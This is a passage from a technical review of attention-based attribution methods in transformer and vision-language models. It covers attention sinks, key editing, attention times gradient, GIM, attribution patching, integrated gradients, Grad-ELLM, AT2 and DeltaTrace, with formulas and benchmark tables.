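The usual measure of a sink detector is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sink above a randomly chosen non-sink token. For this detector, the probability was at least 99% in all seven models. It fell to 25% in one model when tokens were ranked by the length of their hidden states, and to 8% when they were ranked by how short their value vectors were. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing.

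The researchers tested whether the direction causes the attention by editing keys in four of these models, using 20 images. Removing the text sink's direction from the sinks' keys cut their share of the image's attention to zero in three models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the three, the share fell from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their combined share from almost nothing to between 91% and 97%.

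In the fourth model, Pixtral-12B, removing the direction only halved the sink's share. Its ordinary image keys point away from the text sink, so a key with no component in that direction still stands out. The final version of the edit therefore moves the component to the median of the image keys. With *û* as the text sink's key scaled to length 1, and *m* as the median of *k* · *û* over the image, it is

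$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - (k_j\cdot\hat u - m)\,\hat u$$

The edit applies to image tokens with a centred cosine above 0.5, unless more than 2% of the image's tokens pass that threshold. It leaves queries and value vectors unchanged.

### Where the attention goes

In the four models, the edit moved attention from the image sinks back to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. The models gave the same answer as before on 94 to 99% of questions, and accuracy changed by at most three points. Before the edit, the most attended image token was never inside the box. Afterwards it was inside on 16 to 72% of images because the sinks no longer outranked the object, although attention to the object had not increased.

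This edit works like ablation with renormalisation, but it has little effect here because the text sink remains. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the text sink, 15% to a visual sink and 5% to all other tokens. Removing the visual sink raises the other tokens' share only to 5.9%, whereas removing both sinks would raise it to 100%. The value vectors of the visual sinks and the text sink also point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8, so the head adds a similar vector whichever sink it attends to.

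The edit is less safe in small models. In Qwen3-VL-2B, it lowered accuracy from 68% to 61% by creating a new sink in layer 2. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited raised accuracy to 65%. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) finds that the text sink's direction can also control how much attention ordinary image and question tokens receive, and proposes shrinking the component along that direction in all visible keys.

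Cleaning the map matters most when software uses it. The researchers had each model zoom in on the most attended region when it became uncertain during its reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the zoomed region contained the object in 22% of cases with the original map and 90% with the cleaned one. For the models built on Qwen3, deleting the brightest tokens from the map improved object location less than half as much as cleaning did.

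Multiplying attention by its gradient might remove the sinks from the map without changing the keys. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, had already used the clipped product to choose where to zoom in. They compared it with the gradient at the pixels and with relative attention, which divides the attention for the real question by the attention for a request to describe the image. The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-1.5.

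| How the region was chosen | V\* | Reading text in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No zoom | 42.4 | 47.8 |
| Gradient at the pixels | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Clipped product | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| Relative attention | 62.3 | 55.2 |

Attention times gradient picked out useful regions, but relative attention did better on V\*. The comparison doesn't include raw attention, so it doesn't show how much the gradient helped or whether it removed the sinks. A useful crop also doesn't prove that the attribution is faithful, since a region can help the model after zooming even if it had little effect on the first answer.

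### The exception in Gemma-4

Most layers in Gemma-4 use a sliding window, which lets a token attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text and image tokens. In the V\* prompts, the image takes up so many tokens that the question's tokens can't attend to the text sink in these layers. A few image tokens then receive 63 to 81% of the attention to the image. In the layers with full attention, no image token receives a large share.

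The researchers tested this explanation by reducing the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, which brought the text before it into the window. That text then received 37–49% of the question's attention, and the image's share fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. The smaller image was also less detailed, which may explain part of the change.

Gemma-4's image sinks differ from the others in what they contribute to a head's output. The next table shows measurements at each model's peak layer, averaged over heads. The third column is the length of the sinks' combined contribution divided by the length of the head's output. This ratio can exceed 1 because other tokens may partly cancel the sinks' contribution. The last column is the cosine between the head's output with that contribution and its output without it.

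| Model | Share of the image's attention | Relative length of contribution | Cosine with and without sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 0.13 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 1.07 | 0.02 |

Removing the sinks' contribution barely changes the output's direction in the first four models, but rotates it by almost 90 degrees in Gemma-4-E2B. The sinks in Gemma-4-E2B have value vectors of ordinary length, while those in the other four models are less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's.

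*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* concludes that Gemma-4 uses its image sinks. The table shows that the sinks dominate the output of these layers, but not that later layers use what the sinks supply. The key edit doesn't settle this, because it lowered the largest single share of attention only from 15% to 13% in Gemma-4-12B, and the model still gave the same answer on 85% of questions.

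### An experiment to check the product

The product can in principle separate the two cases, because it includes the value vector. Let *c* be the sinks' combined contribution to a head's output, and ρ its length relative to that output. The sum of the sinks' products is *g<sub>i</sub>* · *c*, so

$$\lvert g_i\cdot c\rvert \le \rho\,\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert o_i\rVert$$

The sinks in the first four models have ρ between 0.03 and 0.16, so their products can only be small relative to the lengths of the gradient and the output. Gemma-4's sinks can have large products because their ρ is 1 or more.

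But sinks with a small ρ can still have a large share of the head's total. If the cosine between *g<sub>i</sub>* and *o<sub>i</sub>* is only 0.05, the total is 0.05 times the two lengths, and sinks with ρ = 0.11 could have products more than twice as large. A large ρ doesn't guarantee a large product either, because *c* may be at a right angle to the gradient.

The study did not compute gradients or products, so it is still unknown whether the heuristic works here. A direct check could use Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-12B on the V\* questions. The two smaller Gemma-4 models reuse keys and values across layers, which would complicate removing the sinks. *L* could be the raw score of the model's chosen answer minus that of the runner-up. At each model's peak layer, one would sum every image token's unclipped products over all heads and question positions, then ablate the sinks in the same heads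 and positions without renormalisation and measure the change in *L*.

If the heuristic works, the sinks' attention-times-gradient products should be small in Qwen3-VL-8B and large in Gemma-4-12B for the questions where removing the sinks changes *L*. If removal changes *L* in Gemma-4 but the products are near zero, the first-order approximation has failed. If the products and the change in *L* are both near zero, later layers make little use of the sinks' contribution, despite its length. Repeating the removal and renormalising the remaining attention weights would measure the effect of the sinks holding attention that would otherwise go to other tokens.

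A further run could replace the sinks' contribution with its average over other images. If removing the contribution changes *L* but replacing it with the average does not, Gemma-4's sinks act as a constant bias. If both change *L*, the sinks carry information about the particular image.

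## When one gradient underrates attention that matters

A token whose product is near zero may still matter. Sinks are one example, because they hold attention that would otherwise go to other tokens. The product can also understate a token's importance because it uses a single gradient, measured at the model's current state. That gradient can nearly vanish when several tokens carry the same information, or when a softmax in a later layer is nearly saturated.

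### Two tokens with the same information

When several heavily attended tokens have similar value vectors, lowering one token's score moves attention to the others, so the head's output hardly changes. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. Earlier work had found other kinds of self-repair in language models, in which later layers compensate for a missing part or a normalisation step rescales what remains.

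Suppose a text mentions Paris twice. A head gives 49% of its attention to each mention and the remaining 2% to a full stop. The gradient is 1 for each mention's weight and 0 for the full stop's, so the products of attention and gradient add up to 0.98.

| Quantity | One mention | Both mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Gradient at the pre-softmax score | 0.0098 | 0.0196 |
| Fall in the total after ablation without renormalisation | 0.49 | 0.98 |
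| Fall in the total after ablation with renormalisation | 0.019 | 0.98 |

Removing one mention with renormalisation lowers the total by 0.019, because nearly all of its attention shifts to the other mention. Removing both lowers it by 0.98. The gradient with respect to the score is close to zero because each mention is barely better than the head's average, which consists almost entirely of the two mentions.

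Both mentions have a product of 0.49, so the products in this head are not misleading. Products in earlier layers can be misleading, though. An earlier head may matter only because it makes this head attend to "Paris", which it can do only by changing this head's attention scores. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the earlier head contains the factor 0.0098, so the earlier head's products are tiny. Gradient-based attributions for the input words have the same problem.

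A strong sink weakens this kind of self-repair because attention that leaves one mention goes mostly to the sink instead of the other mention. If a sink with a value vector of zero gets 90% of the attention and each mention gets 5%, the gradient at each mention's score is 0.045, close to its product of 0.05. This suggests that self-repair is mainly a problem in heads that put most of their attention on real words, though that is an inference from the formula.

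To test whether self-repair occurs in practice, Edin and colleagues looked for heads in which several tokens had products above a threshold. They ablated the two largest scores, first separately and then together, and measured the change in the head's total. They did not rerun the later layers, which might have compensated too. In Llama-3.2-1B on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the two separate effects. In the example above, the joint effect is 0.98 and the separate effects sum to 0.038.

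### Changing the backward pass

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) runs the model as usual but changes how it computes gradients. When the backward pass reaches a softmax, GIM divides the scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the attention weights, which makes them more even. In the example, the weights change from 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the gradient at each mention's score doubles to 0.021.

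GIM also treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant, so rescaling cannot hide the effect of a missing part. Finally, it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, such as queries and keys, or attention weights and value vectors, because ordinary gradients would credit both quantities with the full effect.

The higher temperature only partly fixes the problem. If the two mentions held all the attention, at 50% each, the gradient at their scores would be exactly zero at any temperature. Raising the temperature also gives more influence to tokens that received almost no attention.

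Edin and colleagues tested GIM on six datasets and seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They replaced tokens with spaces in order of their scores and measured the drop in the output as a share of its original value. The table shows results on FEVER for two of the models. Better attributions have higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, comprehensiveness | Llama-3.1-8B, sufficiency | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, comprehensiveness | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, sufficiency |
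|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| TransformerLRP | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AttnLRP | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

GIM was far better than the simpler methods and had the best scores in most combinations of model and dataset. Its lead over AttnLRP, from which it took the halving rule, was usually small, and AttnLRP did better on Qwen-2.5-1.5B. In a separate test on the internal vectors of each layer, GIM did best in early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in middle and late ones. One would expect this pattern if gradients lose information at each softmax during backpropagation.

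Most of the improvement, however, came from the halving rule and constant normalisation factors rather than the temperature. For Llama-3.2-1B on FEVER, those two changes raised comprehensiveness from 0.39 with ordinary gradients to 0.60, and the temperature change raised it only to 0.62. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the temperature change lowered comprehensiveness from 0.62 to 0.51. The gradients in that model were about a hundred times larger than in the others, but Edin and colleagues could not show that this caused the drop. They also acknowledge that they have not proved that GIM is more faithful because it corrects for self-repair.

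Redundant tokens also raise the question of what a score should measure. Edin and colleagues compare two such tokens to two soldiers in a firing squad who each fire a fatal shot. Removing one shot would not save the prisoner, but both soldiers are responsible. In their view, a token that would contribute only if another were removed deserves no credit, because it played no part in the actual output.

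This answer is sensible for someone who wants to know where the model got "Paris", but 0.019 is the correct figure for someone who wants to know what would happen if one mention were missing. The comprehensiveness test favours the first purpose because it removes tokens cumulatively and eventually deletes both mentions.

### Attribution patching and saturated attention

Attention times gradient is a special case of a more general method. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two similar prompts, copy one internal value from one run into the other and measure how the output changes. For example, the prompts might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with Mary as the giver. Each internal value requires a separate run. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once from gradients. If *x* is the present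 value and *x′* its replacement, the estimate is

$$\Delta L \approx (x' - x)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching when applied to every head and position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

If *x* is an attention weight and its replacement is zero, the estimate is minus the weight times its gradient. Nanda tried this on the sentence about John and Mary in the smallest GPT-2 model. Ranking heads by their largest absolute product picked out many of the heads that earlier research had identified as important. Links with high attention to irrelevant tokens were filtered out because their gradients were low. But with only one prompt, the products also include whatever made the model predict a name at all. Comparing two similar prompts would cancel that out.

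The estimate is poor when a softmax is saturated, meaning that one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. Suppose a head chooses between tokens A and B, and B's score is 6 higher than A's, which gives B 99.75% of the attention. The gradient of *L* is 1 with respect to B's weight and 0 with respect to A's. Replacing B's key with one from another prompt makes B's score 2 lower than A's. B's weight drops to 12%, so *L* falls by 0.88. But at the starting point, B's weight changes by only 0.0025 per unit of score, so the gradient predicts that a change of 8 will lower *L* by 0.02, which is about 45 times too small.

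As with self-repair, B's own product is accurate here, and the error affects everything that determined the queries and keys. In Pythia-12B, a 2023 language model, *AtP* found many queries and keys that had large effects but low estimates. Many of them changed the attention weights sharply, which suggests that saturation was the cause.

The remedy, from 2024, is to recompute the softmax, as in the earlier example of removing a sink. With *a′* for the exact weights after replacing a query or key, the estimate is

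$$\Delta L \approx \sum_j (a'_{ij} - a_{ij})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

For the head with tokens A and B, this gives −0.88, the correct answer. Recomputing the weights separately for every key would be slow, but changing one key leaves the ratios between the other weights unchanged, so a shortcut gives the same result. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

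The researchers measured the gain by counting the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest effects, including one pass to check each candidate. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching beat the gradient-free alternatives, and the correction improved it further. In Pythia-12B, on a pair of prompts about the countries of Barcelona and Beijing, the correction accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components.

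The same study corrects another error, which can also affect attention times gradient. Suppose a component raises *L* by 1.00 directly but lowers it by 0.90 through its influence on later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. To reduce this error, the researchers block the gradient through one later layer at a time and average the absolute results. This needs a backward pass for every layer, and they recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts, because averaging over many pairs already reduces the error.

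Recomputing the softmax does not account for self-repair. If we delete one mention of Paris, the corrected estimate is a fall of 0.019, which is the true effect of deleting that mention but does not show that deleting both would change the output completely. Real ablation has the same limitation, which a gradient can sometimes avoid. Nanda points out that when a backup head takes over from an ablated one, ablation shows little effect, whereas the gradient can still mark the original head as important.

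### Averaging the gradient

Another response to a misleading gradient is to average many of them. *Self-Attention Attribution* applies integrated gradients to the attention weights in one layer at a time. Let *A* be all the attention weights in the layer, *A<sub>h</sub>* those of head *h*, and *F* the model's output. The method scales all the weights from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way:

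$$\mathrm{Attr}_h = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the method uses 20 equally spaced steps, which take about a second for a 128-token text in BERT-base. With one step, the formula reduces to attention times gradient.

Averaging the gradient helps when the output levels off. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens, each contributing 0.5 to a total *t* = 1, and the later layers turn *t* into *L* = 1 − (1 − *t*)². At *t* = 1 the slope is zero, so both attention-times-gradient products are zero, even though *L* would fall from 1 to 0 without the head's output. As the attention weights grow from zero to their actual values, the slope falls from 2 to 0, with an average of 1, so each token gets an attribution of 0.5. Approximating the average with 20 steps gives each token 0.475.

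In a head from a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, [SEP] had large attention weights but small attributions. The clearest evidence for the method came from removing heads. When only 10% of BERT's heads remained, accuracy on a three-way sentence-comparison task was about 60% when the heads were ranked by integrated gradients and 40% when they were ranked by a single gradient. But the integrated-gradients ranking used each head's largest individual attribution, while the single-gradient ranking used its total effect, so averaging the gradient may not explain the whole difference.

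The researchers also used the attributions to find word patterns that the model relied on too heavily. Inserting one such pattern lowered accuracy on one class of sentence pairs from 82.87% to 0.8%, so at least some high-scoring links strongly affect the model's decisions.

Averaging gradients along the path doesn't capture the effect of a sink holding attention. If the sink's value vector is zero, the gradient with respect to its attention weight is zero at every step, so its attribution is also zero. The attention weights also shrink together along the path, so attention never shifts from the sink to other tokens.

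### Can one vary the attention weights alone?

In their September 2026 critique, Cui and Fan argue that integrated gradients cannot be applied to attention weights because the weights are not independent of the value vectors. The model computes both from the same features.

That is true, but the calculation is still valid within one layer, where we can scale the weights and hold the value vectors fixed. The output is then an ordinary function of the scale, and the attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with no attention in that layer. The plain product also holds the value vectors fixed, and Cui and Fan accept that product as a contribution to the output in their linear model.

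The objection does limit what the attributions mean. Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 2, which adds 1 to the output. Scaling only one of them from zero gives it all the credit, so adding the weight's attribution to the value's would count the same contribution twice. If we scale both together, each gets 0.5, the same split that GIM's halving rule produces. An attribution for attention weights is therefore conditional on the value vectors. It does not describe what would happen if the input text changed, because that would change both the weights and the values.

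Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, raise a different objection, that zero attention is not a neutral starting point because other heads and the residual connections still carry information. For example, if the model gives an answer a probability of 0.7 without any attention in the layer and 0.9 with it, the attributions add up to 0.2.

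This is a fair measure of what the layer's attention added, but it doesn't break down the whole prediction. Two inputs with different starting points are also hard to compare. The point about other heads applies more to Ouyang and colleagues' version, which scales one head, than to the original method, which scales all the heads in a layer together. Both versions leave the other layers active. Ouyang and colleagues address this by designing the model so that its output is neutral when attention is zero, which doesn't help with existing models.

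### Why the model attended to a token

All these scores take the attention weights as given, so they can show that attention to "Paris" affected the output, but not why the head attended to "Paris". Some methods deliberately leave this out by freezing the attention weights, treating them as constants in the backward pass. This avoids the vanishing gradient at the softmax, but it also removes every effect that works by changing where a head attends. TransformerLRP, one of the methods in the GIM comparison, freezes both the weights and the normalisation factors. On FEVER, it beat gradient times input on comprehensiveness in Llama-3.2-1B (0.54 against 0.39) but did worse in Llama-3.1-8B (0.21 against 0.46).

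Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also froze attention weights in its attribution graphs. These graphs show how features influence one another. Features are directions in a model's internal vectors that often match a recognisable concept. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph showed a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not how the model came to attend to that word.

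To fill this gap, Kamath and colleagues break down the pre-softmax score. A query and a key are each linear functions of a token's vector (apart from normalisation). If that vector is a sum of features, with strengths *f* and directions *u*, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\,f_n(j)\;u_m^{\top} W u_n + \text{remaining terms}$$

Here *W* combines the head's query and key matrices, and the remaining terms come from biases and whatever the features don't capture. Each pair shows how much one feature at the attending token and one at the attended token together raised or lowered the score.

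For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the pairs showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally", but only where those heads compute their scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, apparently because later heads started attending to "Sally" when the original ones stopped. When they froze the attention of the heads they were not editing, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many interventions. Freezing attention is therefore useful for preventing this self-repair in an experiment, even though it leaves out part of the explanation.

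Another prompt asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The model says yes, but it says no if "yellow" is replaced with "red". In both cases, the graph traces the answer back to fairly similar features at the word "banana", which doesn't explain why the answers differ. They differ because one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. Attention times gradient could show that attention to "banana" mattered, but it would credit "banana" and not the colour that directed the attention there.

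This breakdown explains individual scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. A head may attend to a sink because the sink's own score is high or because nothing else in the text matches the query. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the score at every position and the feature pairs that lower it, but they have no automatic way to identify which pairs kept the attention from going elsewhere.

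## How the idea performs on current text-generating models

Grad-ELLM, a method from 2026, applies attention times gradient to models that write text one token at a time, but changes the attention weight. AT2, a competing method, instead uses ablations to learn how much to rely on each attention head. DeltaTrace, another competing method, compares the model's run on the actual text with its run on a masked version. All three need access to a model's internal values, so researchers have tested them only on open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

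### Grad-ELLM's token weight

Let *L* be the raw score of the next token and *g<sub>t</sub>* its gradient at the attention output of the last position, *t*. In one layer, Grad-ELLM gives token *j* the score

$$r_j = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_j\,(g_t\cdot v_j)\big), \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{s_{tj}-\min_m s_{tm}}{\max_m s_{tm}-\min_m s_{tm}}$$

The method then combines the scores from a chosen number of layers. If λ<sub>j</sub> were the softmax weight, the formula would be attention times gradient with negative values clipped to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* first derives the formula in that form, then replaces the softmax weight with the query-key match, rescaled so that the lowest match in the text becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

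The change compensates for the softmax, which concentrates attention on a few tokens and leaves most of the map blank. A token the model barely attends to may contain much the same information as one it attends to strongly, and the rescaled match makes both visible.

This greatly reduces the differences between tokens. If the pre-softmax scores in a text span 12 units, a token 6.9 units below the top has a thousandth of the top token's attention weight, but its λ is 1 − 6.9/12, or about 0.42, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to a factor of 2.4. The result no longer estimates the effect of removing a token's contribution, because a token that contributed almost nothing can score highly if the model could have used it. In this respect, Grad-ELLM lies between the attention-times-gradient product and LeGrad, which drops the attention weight entirely.

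### Keeping the same amount of text

The same researchers test attributions by treating each score as a probability. They keep each token's embedding, its initial vector, with that probability and otherwise replace it with zeros. Then they measure how far the next-token probabilities have moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let *d*<sub>keep</sub> be the distance when high-scoring tokens are likely to stay, *d*<sub>remove</sub> the distance when they are likely to go, and *d*<sub>0</sub> the distance when every embedding is zero:

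$$\text{sufficiency} = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{d_{\text{keep}}}{d_0}\right), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{d_{\text{remove}}}{d_0}$$

Higher is better for both. An older version of the test used each method's raw scores, which favoured methods with high average scores. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a sufficiency of 0.132, while four gradient-based methods kept about 20 words and reached about 0.09.

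The new version raises a method's scores to a common power, chosen so that the resulting scores average a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37, and raising them to the power 0.5 brings the average to 0.53. The researchers vary π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The table gives averages over five datasets for two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and each method's time per film review on Llama. Value Zeroing zeroes one token's representation at a time, and ReAGent replaces tokens with suggestions from a second model.

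| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.31 |
| Gradient at the input | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 | 0.63 |
| Input times gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 | 0.63 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 | 6.45 |
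| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 | 45.20 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 | 17.50 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 | 0.32 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 | – |

Grad-ELLM has the best comprehensiveness on both models but ranks seventh of nine on sufficiency. Its lead on Llama comes from one dataset of yes/no questions, where it scored 2.398. Scores above 1 are hard to interpret because they mean that removing some of the text changed the output more than zeroing all of it. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550, behind Value Zeroing (0.568), last-layer attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). On Mistral, it beats random scores by only 0.021. The researchers also chose the number of layers that worked best for each model and dataset, an advantage most other methods did not have.

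A variant of the test freezes the attention weights at their values for the original text. This resembles ablation without renormalisation, so a method derived from the product of attention and gradient should do well. Grad-ELLM had the highest comprehensiveness on Mistral, at 0.664, but came seventh on Llama with 0.500, while Value Zeroing scored 0.532.

### Results with the ordinary attention weight

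The closest test of the plain product is a comparison in which the researchers put the softmax weight back into Grad-ELLM. They removed tokens from the highest score down, 5% at a time, and measured how often the predicted class changed. They also added tokens in the same order, where fewer changes are better. The table gives averages over three classification datasets.

| Method | Llama, removing (higher is better) | Llama, adding (lower is better) | Mistral, removing | Mistral, adding |
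|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM, rescaled match | 0.269 | 0.175 | 0.271 | 0.174 |
| Grad-ELLM, softmax weight | 0.284 | 0.158 | 0.270 | 0.176 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| Input times gradient | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.260 | 0.142 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |

The softmax weight gave better rankings on Llama and made little difference on Mistral, but the clipped product did worse than last-layer attention in three of the four columns. Attention may have scored well partly because of the first token. If attention ranks a sink first, the test removes the sink first, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that this alone can make a model collapse. Even so, these results give little reason to expect multiplying by the gradient to improve word rankings in a text generator.

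### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replace the gradient with something learned in advance. Their method, AT2, gives each head *h* in layer *l* a coefficient θ. For a source *S*, such as a sentence in a document, and a generated passage *Y*, the score is

$$r_S = \sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i\in Y}\sum_{j\in S} a_{ij}^{(l,h)}$$

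Attention times gradient is also a weighted sum of attention weights. Its multiplier differs for every pair of tokens and is computed from the text being analyzed, while AT2 uses one multiplier per head for all texts. AT2 can therefore discount a head that is rarely informative, but within a useful head it can't discount a particular token whose value vector is irrelevant.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 example texts and ablate 32 random sets of tokens in each. Each token has an even chance of removal, and an attention mask hides the removed tokens in every layer and head. They use the sum of the remaining tokens' scores to predict how likely the model still is to write the original passage. They then train the coefficients so that these predictions correlate with the measured probabilities on a logit scale, which stretches values near 0 and 1.

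Random removal also gives sensible scores to repeated information. In the earlier example with two mentions of Paris, removing one mention lowers the total by 0.019 if the other is present and by 0.961 if it is absent. The average is 0.49, which is also the product of attention and gradient for each mention. AT2 can only approximate such averages, because it has a single coefficient for each head.

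Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with three alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters. They measured the drop in log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of random ablations. AT2 consistently beat the length of the gradient at the input and plain attention averaged over all heads. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

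Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as a method that runs 32 ablations per text would use on 2,000 texts. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of a forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass.

### Finding one sentence in a long text

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested AT2 and other methods on a task with a known answer. They hid a sentence containing an invented password in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. They then measured each method's hit ratio, which is the share of its total score that falls on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question. In a second experiment, they deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from documents and measured how well a model could still answer questions about the documents.

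The table shows hit ratios for Mistral-7B and accuracy for Qwen3-14B, in percent. AtMan perturbs the attention to tokens and measures the effect.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Accuracy, 90% deleted | Accuracy, 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Gradient at the input | 10.2 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 10.1 |
| Input times gradient | 13.6 | 1.8 | 41.2 | 9.8 |
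| AtMan | 20.2 | 3.1 | 54.1 | 34.1 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 5.6 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Attention bias optimisation | 45.3 | 15.4 | 65.1 | 51.2 |

AT2 clearly beat the gradient methods, but most of its score went to irrelevant tokens, often punctuation and words such as "the". The hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that goes to relevant tokens, understates how well AT2 ranks tokens. In a text of 10,000 tokens, 72 are relevant. If every irrelevant token scored just 1% as much as every relevant one, the ranking would be perfect, but the hit ratio would be only 42%. The deletion experiment is a better test of ranking, and AT2 stayed well ahead of the gradient methods there.

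The last method in the table, Zhang and colleagues' own, adds an adjustable bias α<sub>j</sub> to the pre-softmax score of token *j* in all heads and layers. It searches for biases that make the answer more likely, with a penalty on their size. By the chain rule, the slope of *L* with respect to α<sub>j</sub> is the sum of the token's score gradients. The method therefore accounts for attention moving between tokens, which attention times gradient leaves out, but it needs a separate optimisation for every text and its results vary between runs.

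### Comparing two runs

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of the model instead of using the first-order approximation. One run uses the actual text, and the other replaces the tokens under study with the end-of-sequence marker. Both runs use the same response. The method divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens, so that their scores add up exactly to that difference.

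In attention, both the weights and the value vectors differ between the two runs. DeltaTrace splits the change in a head's output using the averages of the two runs, marked with bars:

$$\Delta o_i = \sum_j \left(\bar a_{ij}\,\Delta v_j + \Delta a_{ij}\,\bar v_j\right)$$

Suppose a token's weight rises from 0.1 in the masked run to 0.5 in the actual run, and its value rises from 0 to 2. Its contribution then rises from 0 to 1. The change in value accounts for 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 of this, and the change in weight accounts for 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If both the weight and the value start at zero, each gets half of the contribution, as under GIM's halving rule. If only the weight changes, from zero to *a<sub>ij</sub>*, the weight's term is *a<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*, the same quantity that appears in the product.

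The change in weight then has to pass back through the softmax. Let *m<sub>j</sub>* be the slope that reaches the weight of token *j*, and let *a* and *a′* be its weights in the two runs. The slope at the pre-softmax score is

$$\ell_j\,(m_j-\bar m), \qquad \ell_j = \frac{a_j-a'_j}{\ln a_j-\ln a'_j}$$

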